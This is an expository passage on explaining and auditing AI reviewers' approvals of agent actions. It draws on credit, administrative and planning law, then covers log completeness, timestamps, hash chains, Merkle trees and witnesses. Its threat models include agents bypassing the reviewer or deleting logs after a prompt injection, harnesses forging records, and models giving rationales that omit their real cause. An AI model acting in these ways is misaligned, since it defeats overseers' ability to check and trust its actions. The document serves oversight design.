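The second judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk in an automated assessment. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. It also disclosed a score that indicated very good credit, so the explanation didn't seem to describe the assessment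 that led to the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU set a different standard, under which a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a failure to explain. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why the profile behind the refusal differed from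 the score it gave CK.

An explanation therefore has to be true of the particular decision and intelligible to the person affected. The first requirement is harder to meet with language models, because a fluent rationale may leave out what drove the decision. The court's suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result could help. For example, "The reviewer would have blocked this deletion if the bucket had been called db-backups-main" is short, and an engineer can test it by changing the name in the stored input and rerunning the model. A deployer that plans to use such explanations should run the test before the provider retires the model.

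The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must describe the system that made the decision. If a provider has since replaced the model, an accurate description of the current model does not explain the earlier decision.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret meant it did not have to disclose more, and Austrian law generally barred access in such cases. The CJEU rejected that blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests in the individual case and decides how much of it the person may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

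Where the GDPR applies, trade secrecy alone may not be enough to refuse a request for model reasoning that a provider withholds from logs. The duty to explain falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. That will often be the deployer, which may never have had the reasoning. If only the provider stored it, the deployer can't give it to a court unless its contract lets it obtain a copy.

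### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation. Under the current text of *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask a deployer to explain an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including systems for hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

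Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that Article 86 matters only where someone has no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act began to apply in general. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 therefore seems to have nothing to apply to until then.

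It may apply to few systems even then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will cover a system put on the market before that date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

The level of detail required in the explanation is also unsettled. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs notes in its manual for businesses, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), that Article 86 gives no detailed instructions. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must allow people to challenge the decision effectively. That would bring the requirement close to the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

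Few of the approvals that coding agents need would qualify, because actions such as deleting a storage bucket are not decisions about a person. The Annex III category closest to technical approvals is safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but Article 86 expressly excludes it.

### Changes to Article 22 in the EU and the UK

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider reform of digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, appear to have had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early Council compromise dropped the change to the structure of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council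 presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a later draft that restated the individual's right in the introductory recitals.

The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Any line can still change before the two agree. Until then, the existing Article 22 and both judgments stand.

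The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, now lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically. Strict limits remain where a decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it, so the rules would still apply if an employee simply clicked "approve" on everything.

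### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the US

American credit law has the most exact rules on how reasons must be worded. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons. It explicitly rules out saying only that the lender followed its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Even if true, these statements don't give the applicant anything they could correct or dispute.

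The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender can simply list a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against the applicant. The applicant therefore learns which facts mattered but not how the lender used them, which is less than the EU's highest court requires.

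The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. The 2022 circular bars lenders from using a model for credit decisions if they can't give specific and accurate reasons for those decisions, however complex the model is. It also cautions that after-the-fact explanations of a model are only approximate, so lenders must be able to validate them. The 2023 circular warns lenders not to choose the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if it isn't the real one. For example, "purchasing history" would be too vague if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped.

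In May 2025, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, but it seems to have kept both circulars. They interpret a duty that the statute and Regulation B impose, so the duty would remain even if the bureau withdrew them.

Colorado tried to extend similar duties beyond credit. Its 2024 AI Act, as passed, entitles people to a statement of the principal reasons when a high-risk AI system contributes to an adverse decision about matters such as a job, a home or insurance. They can also correct wrong data and appeal. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, and in 2026 they took up a narrower replacement, proposed to start in January 2027. The replacement would also require explanations only for adverse decisions.

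### Reasons given at the time

Administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies, has a stricter rule about timing. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed a Securities and Exchange Commission order against managers who had bought shares in their own company while it was reorganising. The Commission had based the order on what it took to be established court rules about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rules didn't forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order by citing its regulatory experience. The Court refused to consider this argument because the Commission hadn't based the order on that experience.

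The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld the new decision in 1947. The rule therefore requires the authority either to defend its original decision on the original grounds or to openly make a new one, which may reach the same result.

*Chenery* supports keeping an AI reviewer's later explanations in a separate, dated field. A later explanation may show that a deletion was defensible, but a deployer that stored it as the original rationale would be replacing the reason given at the time with a new one, as the Commission's lawyers tried to do.

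In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed the Secretary of Commerce's decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. When he announced the decision, the Secretary explained that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court accepted that he could lawfully have asked the question, but it sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared contrived.

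The Court could reach that conclusion only because it could compare the explanation with records from before the decision. US courts normally accept an agency's stated reasons and look behind them only after a strong showing of bad faith. That presumption makes sense for officials who risk their careers by lying. A deployer has less reason to extend it to a language model, which can omit the cause of its verdict without any intent to deceive. The comparable evidence for a reviewer would be the model's withheld reasoning, the probability of its verdict and the results of tests with altered inputs.

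### Who gets an explanation

Most of these duties protect the person who was refused. Credit law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and Article 86 is available only to people who believe a decision harmed them.

Some American health insurance laws go further and restrict automated refusals. A California law in force since January 2025 bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed clinician to make that decision. Texas passed a similar ban in 2025 on the use of automated systems to make adverse determinations. Neither ban stops an insurer from letting software approve claims.

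Treating refusals and approvals differently makes sense in insurance. A patient who is wrongly refused an operation can suffer within days. A wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, and the insurer chose the software and can fix it. A doctor has also already recommended the treatment. In credit, too, the lender bears much of the loss from a bad loan, although the borrower can also suffer.

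Mistakes by an AI reviewer of commands and payments cause a different pattern of harm. If it wrongly blocks a deletion, the acting agent looks for another way or the user complains. But a wrong approval gives both the agent and the user what they apparently wanted, and the loss may fall on people who never knew about the decision, such as the customers in the running example whose records were in the missing backup. They receive no notice, and none of the laws above would entitle them to the reasons for the approval.

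Complaints can't be relied on to expose bad approvals either. Someone who is refused has a reason to ask questions immediately, but a bad approval often stays hidden until the harm appears. A deployer that modelled its record-keeping on credit law would write detailed reasons for blocks and almost none for approvals. Claude Code's classifier already works roughly this way, with written reasoning for every block but for fewer than one in ten approvals.

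### Precedents for reasoned approvals

Planning law deals with approvals that can harm third parties, because a new building affects the neighbours as well as the developer. The leading English case is *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). A committee of elected councillors approved more than 500 homes in a protected landscape near Dover, although the council's own planning officers had recommended a smaller scheme to limit the damage. CPRE Kent, a countryside charity, challenged the permission in court.

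English law generally required councils to give reasons for refusing permission, but not for granting it. The UK Supreme Court held that the council had broken environmental assessment regulations, which did require reasons for approving this project, and upheld the Court of Appeal's order quashing the permission. It also held that fairness would have required reasons even without the regulations, because the project was highly controversial, conflicted with landscape protection policies and went against the officers' advice.

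The court did not extend this duty to every grant of permission. When a committee follows its officers' recommendation, their report normally gives the reasons. Reasons can be brief, as long as a reader can understand how the authority resolved the main disputed issues. In Dover, the minutes did not adequately explain why the councillors had rejected the officers' advice about the landscape.

This suggests a workable rule for AI reviewers, which approve too many actions to justify each one at length. If the stored rule and input make the reason obvious, as when a user names a test bucket and asks for its deletion, the record needs no written explanation. The reviewer should write a reason when it departs from a rule, overrides a warning or allows something irreversible. The bucket deletion that storage policy 3 forbade met at least two of these conditions, because it broke a rule and nobody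 could undo it.

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug with a new active ingredient, the law requires it to publish its review file, usually within 30 days. The file contains the assessments by its medical, statistical and other reviewers. A summary has to record disagreements within the team and how the agency resolved them. After the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021, anyone could read a review by an FDA statistician who had opposed the approval.

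Until 2025, the FDA generally kept its letters refusing drugs confidential, so the public had detailed reasons for approvals and very little about rejections. Approving a drug exposes patients to it, while the immediate effect of a refusal falls on the company that applied. An AI reviewer's approvals are more like drug approvals than loan decisions.

Recording dissent is also worth copying. If one stage of a reviewer flags an action and a later stage allows it, storing only the final "allow" makes the approval look easier than it was. The record should include both verdicts and the reason the later stage overruled the earlier one. An investigator could then start with the approvals on which the stages disagreed.

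### Applying the standards to an AI reviewer

The following table applies the legal standards to possible rationales for the bucket deletion. None of them binds the deployer in this case.

| Standard | Where it comes from | A rationale that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Regulation B | "Consistent with storage policy" |
| True of this decision | *Dun & Bradstreet* | An accurate description of the model that replaced the reviewer |
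| Given at the time | *Chenery* | A justification generated three months later |
| Genuine | *Department of Commerce* | A standard sentence that the deployer's software attaches to every approval |
| Addresses the main issue | *Dover* | "The user asked for a clean-up", with nothing about whether the request covered this bucket |

The legal remedies are harder to transfer to AI approvals. A court can set aside a badly reasoned order, as happened with the Dover permission, and tell the authority to decide again. But the acting agent deleted the bucket two seconds after the approval, and no later finding about the reasons can restore the data. For irreversible actions, a requirement to give reasons prevents harm only if something checks the reasons before the action runs.

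The length of a good explanation also depends on who will read it. CK needed a few sentences she could understand and use to challenge the refusal, and a full technical account would not have given her that. The engineer needs the rendered input, the model snapshot and the policy version, which would be useless to most customers. A deployer should therefore write the short explanation from the full record and keep both. Without the full record, nobody can later check whether the short explanation describes what the reviewer did.

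## Timestamps, order and missing entries

An approval has at least three times: when the AI reviewer decides, when a system stores the record, and when the acting agent carries out the action. *Chenery* distinguished reasons given at the time of a decision from reasons supplied later. To apply that distinction to an approval record, a reader has to know when the reviewer wrote each part and whether the agent had already acted by then.

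### When only the order matters

The deployer's log shows the approval at 14:03:07, and the cloud service's log shows the deletion at 14:03:09. Suppose the agent actually deleted the bucket without waiting for approval, and a software fault delayed its request until afterwards. The reviewer then approved the deletion at 14:03:12, after it had already happened. If the deployer's clock was five seconds slow, the logs would contain the same two timestamps, and the bucket's name and the hash of the arguments would still match. The two histories differ only in their order, but in the second one the reviewer had no chance to prevent the deletion.

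*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), an individual IETF draft, distinguishes correspondence, which is agreement between two records about what happened, from precedence, which is proof that the decision came first. Matching hashes establish only correspondence, and the draft would require a record to disclose when it can't establish more than that. The draft similarly distinguishes signatures made at the time of the decision, which cover what the reviewer decided, from those made when someone exports the log, which show only what the log contained on that day.

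The time of recording matters for the same reason. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual draft, gives every record a field for whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. A record written before the action can show that a check took place in time to stop it, which even an accurate record written afterwards can't do. The field's value is only a claim by whoever wrote the record.

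### Clock errors and restarting counters

If the deployer's clock can be wrong by up to *a* seconds and the cloud service's by up to *b*, two timestamps show the order of two events only when they differ by more than *a* + *b*. The timestamps for the approval and the deletion are two seconds apart, which is enough if each clock is accurate to half a second, but not if one may be five seconds slow. Financial markets have rules on clock accuracy for this reason. A deployer can at least record how far its clock was from a reference clock that day.

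Sequence numbers don't depend on a clock. If one system numbers its events as they happen, event 212 came before event 213. But the numbers can't order events from two different systems, and some counters restart. According to Anthropic, the counter in Claude Code's exported events begins at 0 whenever the program starts, so a user who closes the program and later resumes the session keeps the same session identifier but gets new numbers. The command that listed the buckets might then be event 840, from the morning, while the approval is event 212, from the afternoon. Anyone who sorted the session by number would conclude that the reviewer approved the deletion before the agent listed the buckets. Anthropic recommends sorting by timestamp, which does depend on a clock, and using the numbers only to break ties.

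Sharif would forbid any record in a session from having an earlier timestamp than the one before it. This rule detects a clock that someone sets back mid-session, but not one that was wrong from the start.

### Trusted timestamps and single-use codes

A time-stamping authority is an outside service that certifies when a record existed. The deployer sends it only the record's hash, and the authority adds the current time and signs both. This is good protection against backdating, because nobody can create an approval today and get a genuine timestamp from three months ago.

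The timestamp is weaker evidence that the approval came before the deletion. It proves only that the record existed by a certain time, so it shows the order only if that time is earlier than the deletion, and the cloud service's own clock may be the only evidence of when the deletion happened. B concludes that the method works only if both sides get outside timestamps. The timestamping authority also has to answer within the two seconds between approval and deletion.

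The draft's other method needs no clocks. When the reviewer approves the deletion, its software creates a random code, and the cloud service won't delete the bucket without it. The service stores the code with its own record of the deletion. Nobody could have known the code before the approval, so the deletion must have come later. The code must stop working after one use, or a single approval could cover any number of deletions. It must also expire so that an agent can't use an approval from weeks ago.

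### Why an intact log can be incomplete

A log is complete when every decision has a record. A hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before it, protects a log's integrity but not its completeness. If someone changes a record in the middle, the later links stop matching, but if the ten newest records disappear, all the remaining links still match.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes an agent that gets approval for a $450 refund and issues it. A moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After the restart, the chain passes every check but has no record of the approval.

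Zhao proves that examining a log alone can never establish that every action complied, because a forbidden action that nobody logged leaves every entry, signature and hash unchanged.

Logs can lose entries in ordinary use. Shaw writes that Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against rules, holds its decision log in memory and drops the oldest entries when space runs out. A gateway for language-model traffic silently lost data from its first audit queue in production, according to its developers. In Claude Code, a deployer can use a script to supply the login details for exporting events to a monitoring system. If the script fails, the monitoring system receives nothing from the session until the script works again.

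### Recording before answering

Software can return an approval immediately and store the record in the background, but a crash between the two steps leaves an approved action with no record. Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that every design must choose between answering sooner and being sure the record will survive a crash, because a system can't guarantee the record until it is safely on disk.

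A completed write can still be lost, because operating systems often keep new data in memory for a while. To prevent this, the software has to force the data onto the disk and wait for confirmation. Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt that records whether it did so. If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests, since continuing would leave a gap in the numbering.

A deployer that records decisions before returning them must also decide what happens when the log is down. The system can fail closed, which means refusing the action, but then a broken database can stop every agent in the company. If it fails open instead, the action runs, and the system can write a gap marker, a note on the local machine that an action ran without a recorded decision. Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to crash the log. A sensible deployer might refuse deletions and payments during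 an outage but let agents continue to run tests.

### Shaw's fault tests

Shaw measured whether recording each decision before returning it works when parts of the system fail. The system, Oathpost, checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules rather than with an AI reviewer, but it has the same recording problem. It adds each decision to a hash chain in a database and waits until the record is on disk before returning the decision. If it can't store the record, it returns an error instead.

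In each run, a test program sent about 30 requests a second for 75 seconds. Every request had its own identifier, and the program kept its own list of the answers. Shaw did five runs without a fault and five for each of 13 faults, causing the fault partway through the run. Some faults crashed or froze the database, cut or slowed the connection to it, or filled its storage. Others stopped the rule engine, the cache or Oathpost itself. Across the 70 runs, the program sent 155,946 requests. Oathpost returned 125,112 decisions and 29,166 errors, and 1,668 requests got no answer.

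Shaw then compared the test program's list with the chain. Every decision that Oathpost had returned appeared exactly once, every record had a request, and all 70 chains passed verification.

A checker that finds no losses might be unable to detect them, so Shaw also tested a weakened version in which the database reported a record as stored before it was on disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs. The test program's list showed that seven decisions it had already received were missing afterwards, at least one in each run. All five chains still passed verification, so checking the chains alone would not have revealed the losses.

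Shaw observed no losses in the main test, but this is weaker evidence than the large number of requests suggests. A record is mainly at risk in the fraction of a second around a crash, and there were only five runs per fault. Shaw also built both Oathpost and the checker, and did not test a power failure or a dishonest operator.

### A decision is not an action

The faults also produced records of decisions that arrived too late or never arrived. In 287 cases, Oathpost recorded a decision but the test program got no answer. Another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of those returned, arrived after the two seconds that Oathpost's client software normally waits. If that software fails closed, it has already refused the action by then, even though the chain may record an "allow". An auditor who counted every recorded approval as an action would include actions that never ran.

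If the client software fails open, it runs the action and writes a gap marker, but Oathpost may still record a decision for the same action. This happened 65 times in a separate test of 17,810 calls, always after a cache crash, and those calls appear in the records as both reviewed and unreviewed. Shaw suggests linking each gap marker to the decision the client gave up on. In the same test, no action in fail-closed mode ran without a recorded approval.

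An action can also take effect without any record that it finished. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested what an agent system does when it crashes after changing an outside service but before recording the result. The agent may repeat the action if it tries again, or be wrong if it assumes success. Three simpler versions of the software each repeated the action in 117 of 200 crash and replay tests, while the full version never did. When the step that checks the outside service was switched off, the software couldn't tell what had happened in any of 100 such crashes.

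If the approval record for the bucket deletion didn't include a result, the engineer would have to check in the cloud service whether the bucket was gone.

### What recording first costs

On Shaw's laptop, Oathpost handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The five repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions a second. Each customer has one chain, which accepts one record at a time, and adding a record took about 13 milliseconds. About 2.5 of those were spent waiting for the disk and much of the rest on messages to and from the database, so a more distant database slows Oathpost down. When Shaw delayed the messages by 50 milliseconds in each direction, Oathpost delivered about one decision a second. Four customers with separate chains together got about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

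Beshane's prototype handled 27,193 requests a second when it didn't wait for the disk and about 242 when it did. The median wait rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The test used a very simple rule and no network, so the 242 isn't directly comparable with Shaw's 58.5.

Nian and colleagues report a delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 99% of actions delayed by at most 23.1 milliseconds. This doesn't contradict the results above, because it measures the trip to the checking service, a scan for risks and the policy check, and the list of components doesn't include waiting for the disk. The figures are also for one action at a time, so they don't show how many actions the system can handle at once.

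For an AI reviewer, the extra delay hardly matters, because the model typically takes a second or more. The limit on decisions per second could matter in a large company. If each agent needed a review every ten seconds, 58.5 decisions a second would be enough for 585 agents. A company with more agents could give each department its own chain.

Reduced availability may be the greater drawback. Xu's full version ran at about one-seventh the speed of a version that failed open. When faults prevented the full version from writing evidence, it left 75 of 100 trials unresolved because it does not mark an action as finished without a record.

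### Comparison with an independent record

Recording first prevents some losses, but it doesn't help if the software never tries to write a record or writes a false one. Finding those cases requires a separate record that neither the acting agent nor the AI reviewer controls.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose false records written by a harness, the program that runs an agent and writes its log. They added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs, the log left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it included a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification every time, but a separate ledger of model traffic and every process and file change exposed the false records in all 28 runs.

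The comparison runs in both directions, so an entry found only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's log, and an entry found only in the log was invented or altered. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. On another set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs until the researchers extended its list of exceptions. Reading the log alone worked much worse. One language model flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones, and a human panel flagged 37% and 10%.

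The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejects a reply if the model requests several actions at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, 19 of 28 logs lacked actions that the model had requested. The logs looked complete, so an investigator would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Whether an independent record exposes a false log entry depends on which events it covers. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues had the harness change a failed test result to a pass before the model received it. The record of the model's traffic therefore contained the same false result as the log. The operating system had recorded the test failure, which exposed the change in all 11 cases.

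For the bucket deletion, the independent record is the cloud service's log. The engineer can match each deletion in it with an approval, using a shared identifier:

| Approval record | Cloud service's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Deletion | The reviewer approved it, if the approval came first |
| Present | No deletion | The agent never ran the command, or the command failed |
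| Missing | Deletion | The agent bypassed the reviewer, the record was lost, or someone else used the account |
| Missing | No deletion | Nothing happened, or the agent acted somewhere that neither system records |

The last row is the hardest to investigate. If the reviewer blocked a deletion and the record of the block was lost, the cloud service has no record to compare with the log, but the model provider may have a copy of the request. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. If the provider still has such copies, a deployer could use them to find reviews missing from its own log.

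Comparing the records can't reveal an action that left no trace in any of them. If the agent copied customer data to an unmonitored laptop without asking for approval, every log could agree and still be incomplete. Shaw quotes an IETF draft saying that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced one. The deployer can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent can reach. If only a gateway has the password for deleting buckets, and it always sends the request to the reviewer first, the agent can't delete a bucket without review. The access settings are the evidence of this restriction, so the deployer should keep a dated copy of them too.

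## Storage that shows tampering

Comparing the approval records with the cloud service's log works only if both still contain what the software originally wrote. Several people and programs could have edited the approval record in the three months before the failed restore.

Tamper-proof storage would prevent edits to a log, while tamper-evident storage allows them but lets anyone who checks the log detect them. Cryptography can only make storage tamper-evident. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that preventing deletion takes hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

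### Who might tamper

An outsider who breaks into the logging machine will want to remove the traces, and can use any keys stored there. The acting agent often runs commands on the same machine as the log, so it could delete log files during a clean-up or because of a prompt injection. Sharif's draft lets an agent write its own records only at the two lowest of five trust levels. At the higher levels, the draft recommends a separate component that signs the records with its own key.

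The deployer is harder to guard against because it owns the machines, the software and usually the keys. It may also have a motive to alter the log, because a record that the user had named the bucket would help the deployer's case if customers demanded compensation for the lost backup.

The provider normally can't edit the deployer's records, but it controls its own, and those may be the only evidence of the rendered input or the model snapshot. In a dispute between them, each company would depend partly on records that the other could have changed.

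### A chain of three approvals

In a hash chain, each record's hash covers the record itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the content of record i, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H is a hash function, usually SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes. This table shows three approvals from the afternoon of the deletion, with invented and shortened hashes.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
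|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | Allow: run the tests | 3b7e… | 8c1f… |
| 212 | Allow: delete bucket "db-backups-old" | 8c1f… | 41d9… |
| 213 | Allow: upload the test report | 41d9… | e07b… |

Suppose someone changes the bucket's name in record 212 to "test-scratch". The record's hash becomes 9a30…, but record 213 still contains the old hash, 41d9…, so a checker finds a mismatch. The checker can't tell the cause from the mismatch alone, because a failing disk or an erasure required by privacy law could also produce one.

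To hide the change, the forger has to put the new hash into record 213, which changes that record's hash too, and then repeat this for every later record in the log. Anyone who controls the whole chain can do this easily. Sharif estimates that preparing and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At 50,000 approvals a month, the forger could rewrite the three months of records since the deletion in about 17 seconds, and the new chain would pass every check.

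For this reason, someone else has to hold a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's current hash and length. Suppose the deployer had sent its insurer a checkpoint that afternoon, giving the log's length as 213 records and its hash as e07b…. The rewritten log would have a different hash at record 213, and a shortened log would have too few records. The insurer could prove that someone had changed the log, but not what the original record contained. Records added after the latest checkpoint can still be rewritten without detection until the next one.

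A complete second copy would also preserve the original text. Sharif recommends keeping an append-only copy, run by someone other than the agent's operator, and comparing the two copies every hour or day.

### Signatures and keys that change

A signature prevents anyone without the secret key from rewriting the log unnoticed. A signature on the latest hash covers the whole log, because that hash depends on all the earlier ones, so the deployer doesn't have to sign every record.

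Whoever checks a signature has to get the public key from a source other than the log. Beshane's verifier never accepts a key just because it is stored next to the signature, since a forger could replace both. A signature also can't reveal tampering if the forger has the signing key, either because they stole it or because they are the deployer.

Schneier and Kelsey found a way to protect old records even after a break-in. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere begin with the same secret key, A₀. For each record j, the logging machine takes three steps:

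1. It uses the current key, Aⱼ, to compute a tag for the latest hash in the chain. Only someone with that key can produce the right tag.
2. It computes the next key by hashing the current one: Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ).
3. It erases Aⱼ.

A hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An intruder who takes over just after record 212 finds the key for record 213 but can't recover the key for record 212, so they can't alter record 212 and give it a valid tag. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag.

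The intruder can delete records but can't replace them convincingly. The intruder also can't cut the log short and pass it off as finished, because the closing record would need a key that the compromised machine has already erased. The trusted machine detects the deletion only when it next receives the log.

Forward security means that someone who steals the current key still cannot forge authentication tags for earlier log entries. Bellare and Yee (2001) formally defined this property in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* and gave constructions with security proofs. In designs with a shared secret, anyone who can check the tags can also forge them. Holt and Seamons (2005) designed *Logcrypt* so that an auditor can check the log without holding the secret.

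Keys that change over time protect old records from an outsider or acting agent that later takes over the logging machine. They don't protect against a deployer that secretly saves each key instead of erasing it. They also can't protect records written after the takeover, since the intruder then controls what the machine writes.

Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that several logging machines regularly write each other's latest hashes into their own logs. If someone then rewrote one log, it would no longer match the hashes stored in the others.

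### Linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses the problem of a dishonest record-keeper. Its model is the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. In the paper's scheme, each certificate issued by a timestamping service contains details of the previous customer's request, including the hash of that customer's document. The service also tells each customer who came next.

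The deployer could bribe the service to backdate an approval so that it appears to come before the deletion, when the reviewer actually made it afterwards. But customers from the claimed time already hold certificates linked to other documents, and a sceptic can ask to see them. To hide the fraud, the service would need a chain of accomplices longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

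A second scheme needs no central service. The document's hash determines, effectively at random, which k users must sign the document together with the current time. A forger has to keep altering the document until its hash selects only accomplices. If a fraction ε of the users are dishonest, this takes about (1/ε)ᵏ attempts. If half are dishonest and k = 40, the forger needs about a trillion attempts. Even if nine in ten were dishonest, k = 263 would give the same protection.

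The company Surety has used the linking scheme commercially since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Surety's *Our Technology* explains that the company prints a summary hash in *The New York Times* every week. Nobody can alter every printed copy, but a deployer that relied only on a weekly notice could still rewrite several days of approvals before the next one appeared.

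### Merkle trees

A hash chain is an awkward way to prove a single approval. To show a customer that record 212 belongs to the log behind a checkpoint, the deployer has to hand over everything that came after it. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. For four records with hashes L₁ to L₄, the tree is:

a = H(L₁ ‖ L₂)  
b = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)  
root = H(a ‖ b)

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the deployer supplies that record, L₁ and b. The customer computes L₂, then a, then the root, and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. This is an inclusion proof, and it doesn't require the customer to read any other record.

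Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A million is about 2²⁰, so proving one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that a classic hash chain might need 800 MB to prove one event among 80 million, while the tree-based prototype needed 3 KB.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the earlier one unchanged. Suppose the customer kept the root for four records and the log now has eight. The new root should equal H(old root ‖ c), where c is the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The deployer supplies c, and the customer calculates the result. If it matches the new checkpoint, nobody has changed the first four records. Proofs for other log lengths take a few more hashes.

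The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* relies on the same kind of proof for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The method takes little computing time. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, and checking one inclusion proof took about four microseconds.

These proofs are useful only if someone requests them. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its operator knows nobody will audit a particular record. In their design, whoever submits an event must immediately pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors. For AI approvals, the gateway that carries out a deletion could do this automatically.

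### Different logs for different people

A deployer can defeat all of these checks by keeping two logs, one showing customers that the user named the bucket and another showing the insurer that the user didn't. Each log has valid signatures and passes its own inclusion and consistency proofs. This is called a split view, and according to the IETF standard, it can circumvent auditing.

Customers and insurers can expose a split view by comparing checkpoints. Two signed checkpoints with the same length but different hashes prove misconduct, because *tlog checkpoint*, a specification for such logs, forbids an operator from signing both. But customers and insurers seldom make this comparison, so a witness can do it for them.

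A witness is an outside service that stores the latest checkpoint it has verified for each log. Under the protocol in *tlog witness*, the log's operator sends the witness each new checkpoint with a consistency proof. If the proof is valid, the witness adds its signature and the time. It doesn't need to keep a copy of the log or read any approvals. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it, which *tlog cosignature* describes as a defence against split views.

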